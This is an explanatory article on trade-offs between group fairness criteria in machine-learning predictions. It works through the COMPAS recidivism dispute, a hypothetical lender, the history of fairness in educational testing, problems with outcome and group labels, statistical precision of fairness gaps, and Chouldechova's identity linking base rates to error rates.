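# Trade-offs between group fairness criteria in machine-learning predictions

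## Scores, error rates and the three kinds of group fairness

Group fairness is a family of statistical conditions for checking whether a predictive model works the same way for different groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white defendants. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, commit another offence, fall ill or succeed in a job. Each condition compares some rate between the groups, such as the share of people the model picks out or how often it is wrong about people who do not reoffend. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is called the protected attribute. A model can satisfy one condition and fail another on the same people, even though most of the conditions sound like the same demand for equal treatment.

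The best-known case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists had used a public records request to get two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and about 4% of the matches were wrong in a sample of 400 cases. They counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

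ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a score above 4, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low score (48%, compared with 28% of Black defendants).

Northpointe answered that the label meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of the people given it in each group reoffended. ProPublica's own counts support this fairly well, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with scores above 4 had a new arrest. Three criminal-justice researchers, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and reached a similar conclusion about the score. They predicted rearrest from age, gender and COMPAS score, and found that adding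 race to the model made no significant difference. In the high-risk band, 73% of white and 75% of Black defendants had a new arrest, and in the medium band 53% and 56% did. The rates differed more in the low band, at 29% and 35%.

None of these figures contradicts the others. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used the same records, with ProPublica's own filtering, and reproduced both sides' findings. The data cover 6,150 defendants, 3,696 of them Black and 2,454 white. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, as measured by new arrests. Chouldechova traced the conflict between the two sets of findings to this difference in reoffending rates.

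### From a score to a confusion matrix

A score is the number that a model gives a person, and its users often read it as the probability of the outcome. To act on it, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags a person. ProPublica's threshold was 4. A threshold of 7 would flag far fewer people and produce different errors, so error rates depend on both the scores and the threshold. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a group for whom the outcome actually occurs, and it does not depend on the threshold.

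A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 500 will default, and in group B, 200 will, so the base rates of default are 50% and 20%. The lender's model flags 80% of future defaulters and 20% of future repayers in each group, and the lender refuses everyone the model flags. If we knew every applicant's outcome, we could sort them into the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix. A true positive is a flagged applicant who would default, and a false positive is a flagged applicant who would repay. A false negative is an unflagged applicant who defaults, and a true negative is an unflagged applicant who repays.

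| | Lender, group A | Lender, group B | COMPAS, Black defendants | COMPAS, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 | 532 | 461 |
| False positives | 100 | 160 | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 | 990 | 1,139 |
| All people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The COMPAS columns use ProPublica's counts and treat a score above 4 as a flag. Much of the dispute is about which denominator to use. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants. Dividing that number by all the Black defendants who did not reoffend (805 + 990) gives the 45% false positive rate that ProPublica reported. Dividing it by all the Black defendants whom the tool flagged (805 + 1,369) gives 37%. The same calculations for white defendants give 23% and 41%, so the error rate is much higher for Black defendants on the first calculation and slightly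 higher for white defendants on the second.

Someone who did not reoffend and wants to know how likely people like them were to get a bad score needs the false positive rate. A judge considering a flagged defendant needs the share of flagged defendants who reoffend, because the judge knows about the flag but not yet the outcome.

### The criteria and the lender's results

Researchers have proposed many criteria for group fairness and often given one criterion several names. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology". There are three main kinds of criteria. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, distinguish them by what they compare across groups: the scores of everyone, the scores of people with the same outcome, or the outcomes of people with the same score.

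In the formulas below, Y = 1 if the outcome occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. D = 1 if the model flags the person, S is their score and G is their group.

**Independence** concerns the scores of everyone, whatever happens to them later. For a yes-or-no decision it becomes demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, which holds when the flag rates are equal:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

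The lender flags 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A (50%) and 320 of 1,000 in group B (32%), so demographic parity fails because the flag rates differ. The general form of independence is stricter and requires equal flag rates at every threshold. It ignores the actual outcome, Y, so a lender could satisfy it by refusing people at random. Chouldechova thought the criterion suitable for hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may favour equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

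**Separation** compares people who have the same outcome. Its version for decisions is equalized odds, which consists of two equalities:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The first line compares true positive rates, and the second compares false positive rates. The lender's model catches 400 of 500 defaulters in group A and 160 of 200 in group B, which is 80% in each group. It wrongly flags 100 of 500 repayers in A and 160 of 800 in B, which is 20% in each group. Equalized odds therefore holds, as does equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that requires only the first line. The name "equal opportunity" fits best where a flag brings something good, such as a job offer to a person who would do the job well. Where a flag means refusal, the applicants with the most to lose are those who would have repaid, and the false positive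 rate is the share of them who are refused.

The argument for separation is that people who behave the same way should be treated the same way. If a lender refused applicants who would repay more often in one group than in the other, those applicants would have done nothing to deserve the higher refusal rate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, stated this idea for scores without a threshold. Their "balance for the positive class" requires that people for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups, and "balance for the negative class" requires the same for people for whom it does not occur.

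**Sufficiency** starts from the score or the flag and compares what happens afterwards. Predictive parity is the version for flagged people:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Both sides of the equation are positive predictive values (PPV). In group A, 400 of the 500 flagged applicants default, a PPV of 80%. In group B, 160 of 320 do, a PPV of 50%. Predictive parity therefore fails by 30 percentage points. Default rates also differ among the applicants the model does not flag, at 20% in group A and about 6% in group B.

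Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every value of the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and each group g

Calibration requires that, among applicants with a score of 0.3, 30% default in group A and 30% in group B. Sufficiency requires only that the two shares be equal. Chouldechova used the word "calibration" for this looser condition. Of the two conditions, COMPAS can directly meet only the looser one, because a score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability. As Kleinberg and colleagues explained, without calibration a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group. A loan officer who knew that flags were right 80% of the time in one group and 50% in the other would soon give less weight to flags in the second.

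| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Lender, A and B | COMPAS, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | flag rate | 50% and 32% | 59% and 35% |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | 80% and 80% | 72% and 52% |
| Equalized odds | true positive rate, and also | 80% and 80% | 72% and 52% |
| | false positive rate | 20% and 20% | 45% and 23% |
| Predictive parity | positive predictive value | 80% and 50% | 63% and 59% |

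The lender's model and COMPAS meet nearly opposite criteria. The lender's model has equal error rates, which ProPublica found COMPAS lacked, but its flags do not mean the same thing for each group, as Northpointe argued COMPAS's did. COMPAS's positive predictive values differed by four points, a gap that Chouldechova treated as consistent with predictive parity. Both models fail demographic parity.

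The table omits calibration because a confusion matrix doesn't contain enough information to determine it. If the lender's model gave one score to everyone it flags and another to everyone else, it would fail calibration as well as predictive parity, because no single score can be the right probability for flagged people who default 80% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. With more than two scores, the model can be calibrated even though it fails predictive parity.

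### Why a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity

Suppose that the scores behind the lender's decisions look like this.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: defaults | Group B: people | Group B: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 96 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 640 | 32 |

The score is calibrated within groups, meaning that among people in a group with the same score, the share who default equals that score. Of the people with a score of 0.80, for instance, 80% default in group A and 80% in group B. With a threshold of 0.30, the model flags 500 people in A, of whom 400 default, and 320 in B, of whom 160 default. This reproduces the lender's confusion matrix exactly, so the positive predictive values are still 80% and 50%.

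When a score is calibrated, the PPV at a threshold is the average score of the people above it. In group A, everyone above the 0.30 threshold has a score of 0.80, so the PPV is 0.80. In group B, three quarters of the people above the threshold have a score of 0.40 and the rest have 0.80, so the PPV is 0.50. A given score means the same in both groups, but the PPVs differ because the flag doesn't distinguish 0.40 from 0.80, and the two groups have different proportions of each.

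Raising the threshold to 0.50 reverses the results. The model still flags 500 people in group A but only the 80 people with a score of 0.80 in group B. The PPV is 80% in both groups, so predictive parity now holds, but the error rates now differ. The model catches 80% of defaulters in group A and 32% in group B, and it wrongly flags 20% of repayers in A and 2% in B. The model and its scores have not changed, so saying that a model "satisfies equalized odds" or "satisfies predictive parity" means little without specifying the threshold.

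The example also shows that equalized odds can hold even when the scores violate separation. At the threshold of 0.30, the two groups have equal error rates, but defaulters have an average score of 0.68 in group A and about 0.46 in group B. The scores therefore fail balance for the positive class, which a tester could not detect from the flags alone.

Calibration guarantees predictive parity only when a score has two possible values. In the first version of the paper on COMPAS, Chouldechova (2016) called it "easily verified" that a score with the same meaning in both groups has the same PPV in both at any cutoff. Chouldechova corrected this in the 2017 version, explaining that the result depends on how the scores are distributed in each group. The COMPAS score was approximately calibrated, but it satisfied predictive parity only at thresholds of 4 or higher. It could not do so at every threshold,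 because at the lowest one the tool flags every defendant and the PPV equals the base rate, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

### The same conflict in educational testing

Psychometricians, who study how tests measure ability, had worked through many of the same questions half a century earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether college entrance and employment tests discriminated against Black applicants. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal answer. Cleary proposed fitting one regression line to predict later grades from test scores, and calling the test biased against a group if the line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for its members. This criterion is related to sufficiency. Flores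 and colleagues followed the same tradition when they defended COMPAS by comparing regression slopes and intercepts between Black and white defendants and appealing to the testing profession's published standards.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select too few people from one group. He wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. The invented lender would fail this standard because it approves 500 applicants in group A, where 500 would repay, but only 680 in group B, where 800 would repay.

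In the same year Richard Darlington restated the rival definitions as rules for how strongly a test score may correlate with group membership. Suppose that actual success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score. Darlington's version of Cleary's rule then permits a correlation of 0.4 between group and score (0.2 divided by 0.5), and his version of Thorndike's rule permits 0.2. A third rule, which corresponds to separation when the variables follow a joint normal distribution, permits 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5). The fourth, an early form of demographic parity, permits no correlation. Darlington showed that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or success has no correlation with group membership.

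The criteria now used in machine learning followed within a few years. In *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program in 1972 and a journal article in 1973, Cole compared six models of fair selection. One was new. Cole named it the equal opportunity model, and it requires that applicants who would succeed if selected have the same chance of selection in every group. Cole objected that the regression approach works against groups for whom the test predicts poorly. Their predicted results cluster near the group's average, so a member needs a higher test score to be selected, even though the extra uncertainty might seem a reason to lower the required score. Robert Linn described predictive parity in 1973 without recommending it, and in 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick stated the pair of equalities that machine-learning researchers reintroduced forty years later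 as equalized odds.

Petersen and Novick did not recommend their pair of equalities either. They argued that selection should maximise expected utility, with an explicit value for reducing disadvantage. In *A comparison of three models for determining test fairness*, a 1978 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Lewis held that the choice of model had to remain subjective and depend on the testing agency's goals. By then, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness had almost stopped. In 2001, Cole called the results of that research disappointing because no statistic had emerged that could show unambiguously whether a test was fair.

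## Choosing the outcome and groups to test, and computing the gaps

The lender's table was built as if we knew which applicants would default and which group each belonged to. Real data contains recorded outcomes, which may not measure what the model's users care about, and group labels, which are often incomplete. Errors in either affect every rate computed from it, so the tester has to check both before comparing rates.

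### The outcome label

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms. The study used the algorithm's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients in one health system. That system automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

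The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted the next year's medical costs without using race. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A given score therefore corresponded to roughly the same cost in both groups, and a fairness test that used cost as its outcome would have passed the algorithm. The researchers also compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The results differed because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers attributed this gap to barriers to care and to Black patients' experience of the health system.

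Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They tested the effect of changing the label separately, by training new models on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. People sometimes misreport the simulation's larger increase as the effect of changing the label. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, attributes the whole increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on more than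 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label combining cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Criminal records raise a similar problem, because police do not catch everyone who offends. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, warn that a count of past offences can reflect racial bias in policing. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, one heavily policed and one lightly policed, and that a tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in both. Police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 100 in the lightly policed group, and being flagged does not affect a reoffender's chance of arrest. A tester who relies on arrests will count the remaining reoffenders as people who did not reoffend. Although the true gap is zero on both measures, the tester will find a false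 positive rate of 34% in the heavily policed group and 40% in the lightly policed one, and a PPV of 43% and 14%.

Arrest records can also hide a gap. If the tool wrongly flagged 37% of the people in the heavily policed group who really did not reoffend, compared with 30% in the other group, the false positive rate measured from arrests would be 40% in both. The COMPAS figures of 45% and 23% are also based on arrests. If police in Broward County were more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, the true gap was probably wider than the measured one.

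Lenders have a different problem, known as selective labels, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The invented lender's records would show 100 defaults on 500 loans in group A (20%) and 40 defaults on 680 loans in group B (6%), although the base rates among all applicants were 50% and 20%. Without assumptions about the people it refused, the lender could say only that the base rate was between 10% and 60% in group A and between 4% and 36% in group B, so it couldn't tell which group had the higher rate.

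Suppose the lender wants to replace its model and tests two candidates on its past loans. The table shows how many defaulters each candidate flags.

| | Among defaulters who got loans | Among defaulters whom the lender refused | True TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1, group A | 40 of 100 | 360 of 400 | 80% |
| Candidate 1, group B | 8 of 40 | 152 of 160 | 80% |
| Candidate 2, group A | 40 of 100 | 360 of 400 | 80% |
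| Candidate 2, group B | 16 of 40 | 112 of 160 | 64% |

The lender sees only the first column of numbers. Candidate 1 appears to have a TPR gap of 20 points (40% and 20%) and candidate 2 appears to have none, but the true gaps are 0 and 16 points, so the lender would choose the wrong model. It can learn the missing outcomes only by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse, ideally a random sample, which costs money.

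Public datasets have the same defect. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used data from Lending Club, a US online lender, and kept only loans that had been paid off or that borrowers had failed to repay, which reduced 2,260,701 records to 1,348,099. Other datasets record someone's earlier decision instead of an outcome. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) tested models on US mortgage applications labelled approved or denied, and noted that this task reproduces past lending decisions. If a prejudiced loan officer had made those decisions, a model that copied them perfectly would make no errors in either group and would satisfy equalized odds.

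### Missing group labels

Many organisations never asked people for their race or disability status, and some people decline to answer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, adds that the gaps in the data may differ by group, in which case dropping everyone without a label can change the rates of those who remain. Treating "unknown" as its own group has problems too. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a correction method, applied to a vendor's early-warning system, that assumes the smallest group is the disadvantaged one. The smallest age group was the 778 people whose age was unknown, so the method treated them as disadvantaged.

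Another option is to impute the attribute, for example by estimating people's race from their surname and neighbourhood. Suppose the lender has no group labels and uses a method that guesses correctly for 80% of the people in each group. The group it labels A then contains 800 members of A and 200 members of B. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's decisions, the measured flag rates are 46% and 36%, and a true gap of 18 points shrinks to 11 (calculated before rounding the rates).

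The wrong guesses may well be related to the decisions, though. The method may place members of A in B because they live in richer neighbourhoods, and the lender's model may flag them less often for the same reason. If the model flags 20% of the misplaced members of A and 50% of the misplaced members of B, the measured flag rates are 56% for A and 26% for B, and the gap grows to 30 points. The tester therefore can't correct the gap knowing only that an imputation method is 80% accurate. The tester also needs a sample of people whose group is known, to check whether the method's errors are correlated with the model's flags.

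### Combined groups

Even with complete labels, a tester who checks one attribute at a time can miss a gap. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in four groups, and its model flags 50% of older women, 30% of younger women, 30% of older men and 50% of younger men. The flag rate is 40% for women and for men, and also 40% for older and for younger applicants. Separate tests by sex and by age would show no gap, even though the model flags older women more often than younger women.

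Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied how to find such groups when there are many attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes there are already 1,024 ways to combine all ten. Nor can anyone demand equal rates for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. The researchers therefore considered only groups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can describe, and they weighted each group's gap by its size. For flag rates, their condition is

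P(g) × |P(D = 1 | g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ γ, for every group g in the chosen collection

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. Older women in the example make up a quarter of the applicants and have a flag rate 10 points above the average, which gives 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. A group containing 1% of applicants, all of whom the model flags, would give only 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. The weighting makes sense statistically, since small groups give unreliable estimates, but it also means that a model can meet a strict tolerance while treating a small group terribly.

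Their main result is that looking for the worst-treated group amounts to a prediction problem. The tester tries to predict whether the model flags people from their protected attributes alone. Suppose the model flags half of all people. If some rule predicts its flags better than guessing, then either the people who fit the rule or the people who don't must have an unusual flag rate, and the rule describes the group. To audit false positive rates, the tester does the same using only people for whom the outcome did not occur.

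Searching for a badly treated group is equivalent to a prediction problem that theorists call weak agnostic learning. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method solves this problem on every dataset, even for rules as simple as "female and over 60 and disabled". But standard methods such as logistic regression often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit and train models on a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes. A tester who searches for groups this way should use one half of the data for the search and measure the gaps in the other half, because a search through thousands of groups will find one that looks badly treated only by chance.

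It is less clear how common hidden gaps are. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues, in which common correction methods often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial gaps in combined groups. Tomar's results suggest some caution. In 31,154 cases where a correction had narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point, results for groups combining race and sex got worse 69.9% of the time, but uncorrected models that differed only in their random seed showed the same pattern 55.0% of the time.

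### Multicalibration

Scores can also be calibrated even if they ignore differences between people in the same group. The lender could give everyone in group A a score of 0.50 and everyone in group B a score of 0.20. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, but the many people in group A who were almost certain to repay would all get a bad score. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) discusses a mortgage lender that does much the same to a poor community because it gains more from learning to tell applicants apart elsewhere.

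Their answer is multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups:

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) − s| ≤ α, for every score s and every group g in the collection

The full definition makes an allowance for scores that very few members of a group receive. If the collection of groups includes members of A who have held the same job for ten years, and 10% of them default, giving them all a score of 0.50 breaks the condition. The groups can be defined using any information in the data, including information unrelated to a protected attribute. Each group must be fairly large, and a simple computation must be able to identify its members.

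Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a developer can adjust any existing model to be multicalibrated without increasing its average squared error, so the criterion sacrifices less accuracy than most others. However, it can require a lot of computation. Finding a multicalibrated score is as hard in the worst case as weak agnostic learning, and the running time of their basic algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups. Multicalibration also does not equalise error rates or test whether the outcome label is appropriate, so a score that was multicalibrated for medical costs could still understate Black patients' need for care.

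### Differences, ratios and thresholds

After choosing the outcome and the groups, the tester can compute the gap as a difference or a ratio. The size of the difference is the same whether the tester counts flags or approvals, but the ratio can change. The lender flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a difference of 18 points and a ratio of 0.64. The approval rates are 50% and 68%, which also differ by 18 points but have a ratio of 0.74. The discrepancy between the ratios is larger when the outcome is rare. Flag rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 0.50, while the matching approval rates of 98% and 99% have a ratio of 0.99.

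Narla describes two common conventions: accepting a difference below 0.1, and accepting a ratio of at least 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidance). The two can easily disagree. Approval rates of 5% and 2% pass on the difference but fail on the ratio, while rates of 95% and 80% fail on the difference but pass on the ratio. Narla treats the 0.1 figure as a research convention with no legal force. Testers have to decide how large a gap matters in their case, and publishing both the difference and the ratio helps.

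With more than two groups, the tester must also choose what to compare. The tester can fix a reference group in advance or subtract the lowest rate from the highest. The difference between highest and lowest tends to grow with the number of groups, since the extremes are often small groups with unusual results, so Tomar left out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Such details can change the conclusion. Narla tested one correction method in 14 cases that started with a large gap, and it failed to reduce the gap in five. All five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data.

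Gaps also depend on the threshold, as the lender's calibrated scores showed at 0.30 and 0.50. The next table adds a threshold of 0.10. Each gap is the rate in group A minus the rate in group B, in percentage points.

| Threshold | Flag rate | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 64 | 16 | 76 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 42 | 48 | 18 | 0 |

The tester should report the main result at the threshold the lender actually uses, and should write down that threshold before seeing any gaps. The other rows show what would happen if the lender became stricter or more lenient. A badly placed threshold can make a test meaningless. At a threshold of 0.5, one language model that Zhang and Chu used as a classifier flagged 0.094% of people in a task where 45.4% had the outcome. When a model flags almost nobody, large groups will have nearly equal flag rates however it treats them.

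A calibration curve requires no threshold. The tester sorts people into bands by score and plots the share of each group's members in each band who had the outcome. If the curves lie on top of each other, a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the two groups' curves nearly coincided for cost but clearly differed for chronic conditions. Wide bands can mislead because the groups' average scores within a band can differ, which is also why a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. A single band from 0.30 to 1.00 would show a 30-point gap between the lender's two groups even though the scores are calibrated. Plotting each group's point at its own average score within the band removes the problem.

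### How precise the gaps are

The lender's TPR gap was exactly zero, but it came from a limited number of people. Only defaulters count towards the true positive rate, so the sample is 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, even though each group has 1,000 applicants. For two independent groups, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.033

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±6.6 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other intervals.

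| | Gap, A minus B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18 points | ±4.2 |
| True positive rate | 0 points | ±6.6 |
| False positive rate | 0 points | ±4.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 30 points | ±6.5 |

The flag rate and PPV gaps are clearly real. The TPR result is weaker than it looks, because the data are compatible with a true gap of six points in either direction. If the lender had promised to keep the gap below five points, this test could not show whether it had kept that promise. Quadrupling the sample halves the interval, so narrowing it to ±2 points would take nearly eleven times as many applicants.

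In the COMPAS dispute, the confusion matrix counts give a false positive rate gap of 21 points, plus or minus 3, and a positive predictive value gap of 3.8 points, plus or minus 3.9. The second interval barely includes zero, so the data don't quite rule out equal predictive values.

Gaps are much more uncertain for combined groups. If group B includes 100 older women, of whom 20 default, the interval for the TPR gap between those 20 and the group's other defaulters is about ±18 points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that testers who compare the gap alone with a fixed limit raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes using a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones, and reporting the smallest gap detectable with the data. For the lender's TPR,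 the smallest gap that a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting is about nine points.

These formulas assume that each record is a different person. Hospital data often contain several records per patient, and treating those records as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Obermeyer and colleagues had 11,929 yearly records for 6,079 Black patients and calculated their intervals by patient.

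Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model has no gaps and the tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, but this is so strict that it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the tester reports. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by the number of comparisons, and reports every gap up to that point.

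*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of a language model adapted for speech, used this method to test whether compressing the model's input changed its unfairness. Two of the seven comparisons remained significant after the correction. The researchers also trained the model six times and compared the two runs that differed most, but they did not treat this comparison as a significance test because they had picked the pair after seeing the results.

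### Models that differ only by chance

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about one trained model, but developers retrain their models regularly. Training involves random choices, such as which records the model learns from, so two equally accurate models can have quite different gaps.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured this on a large scale, using three public datasets (on income, employment and mortgages) and three common methods (logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees). For each combination of dataset and method, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models per sample, each on a random part of it. They computed the gap in flag rates between white people and everyone else. The highest and lowest gaps were often about 20% apart, while accuracy usually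 varied by less than 5%. Since they measured the gaps on the full datasets, small test samples can't explain the spread.

A developer could use this variation to find a fairer model with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the first 60 or so models, after which each additional model narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. A developer could also retrain until one model happened to pass and report only that one. Hays and colleagues expect less variation in industry, where lenders may train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, so the 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for a large bank.

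The speech study found that randomness in training could add more uncertainty than people normally report. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, results from the six training runs spread 2.7 times wider than the interval from a single run. Tomar's audits compared several correction methods to recommend one. The recommendation changed in 53.8% of reruns with a new seed, but in only 37.3% of cases when some or all of the group labels were hidden from the correction methods. The reruns also drew different records, so the 53.8% reflects more than randomness in training.

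Other papers found less variation between seeds. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), it was small compared with the differences between training methods on most datasets. In *Fairness Theatre*, the rates for gender and residency were the same across all 20 seeds. The only way to find out how much a particular model varies is to retrain it a few times.

Even a fixed model can give different results on different computers. Zhang and Chu kept the models, data and thresholds the same and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. When they ran a language model with 24 billion parameters in a compressed number format, it flagged 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between its flag rates for women and men fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which changed its result from fail to pass under a five-point limit. Such reversals happened only in borderline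 cases. For their smaller language model and two kinds of simpler model, reduced-precision formats changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail results where the confidence interval included the limit, and none of the other 43.

### What to report

The most useful thing a tester can publish is the confusion matrix for each group, including combined groups, at the threshold in use and a few others. Readers can calculate every rate in this section, with approximate confidence intervals, from those counts, but not from percentages published without their denominators. Chouldechova could reproduce both sides' findings about COMPAS because ProPublica had released its data.

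The counts need some explanation alongside them:

- What the outcome label records, what it stands in for, and which people have no recorded outcome. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also have the report say who chose the objective and what the alternatives were.
- Where the group labels came from, how many people have none, and which groups the tester left out for being too small. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools already require a count of people in unknown categories, and they allow testers to exclude categories with less than 2% of the data.
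- Which gaps and limits the tester chose before seeing the results, and how many comparisons the tester made in total.
- How far the gaps moved when the developer retrained the model, and which hardware, software and number format produced the scores.

Tomar also recommends reporting how often the worst-off group changes from one run to the next, which existing standards leave out. In Tomar's data, it changed 58.4% of the time between uncorrected runs that differed only in their seed. The group that a report names as worst-off after a single run may therefore not be the worst-off group in the next run.

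## Why the criteria conflict when groups have different base rates

The lender's model has the same error rates in both groups, but 80% of the people it flags in group A default, compared with 50% in group B. A larger sample would measure this 30-point gap more precisely but wouldn't close it. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who default, depends on the base rate as well as the error rates. When base rates differ, a model with equal error rates that catches some defaulters and wrongly flags some repayers must therefore have a different positive predictive value in each group.

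### Chouldechova's identity

Consider a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome occurs for pN of them, and the model flags a share TPR of those, which gives TPR × pN true positives. Among the people it flags, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. At a PPV of 80%, for example, there is one false positive for every four true positives. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome does not occur gives the false positive rate:

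FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. The identity holds for any yes-or-no prediction that correctly flags at least one person, whether a model or a judge makes it. The base rate p enters through the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), which are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

Suppose the lender wants a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 80% in both groups. The false positive rates must then be

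Group A: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05

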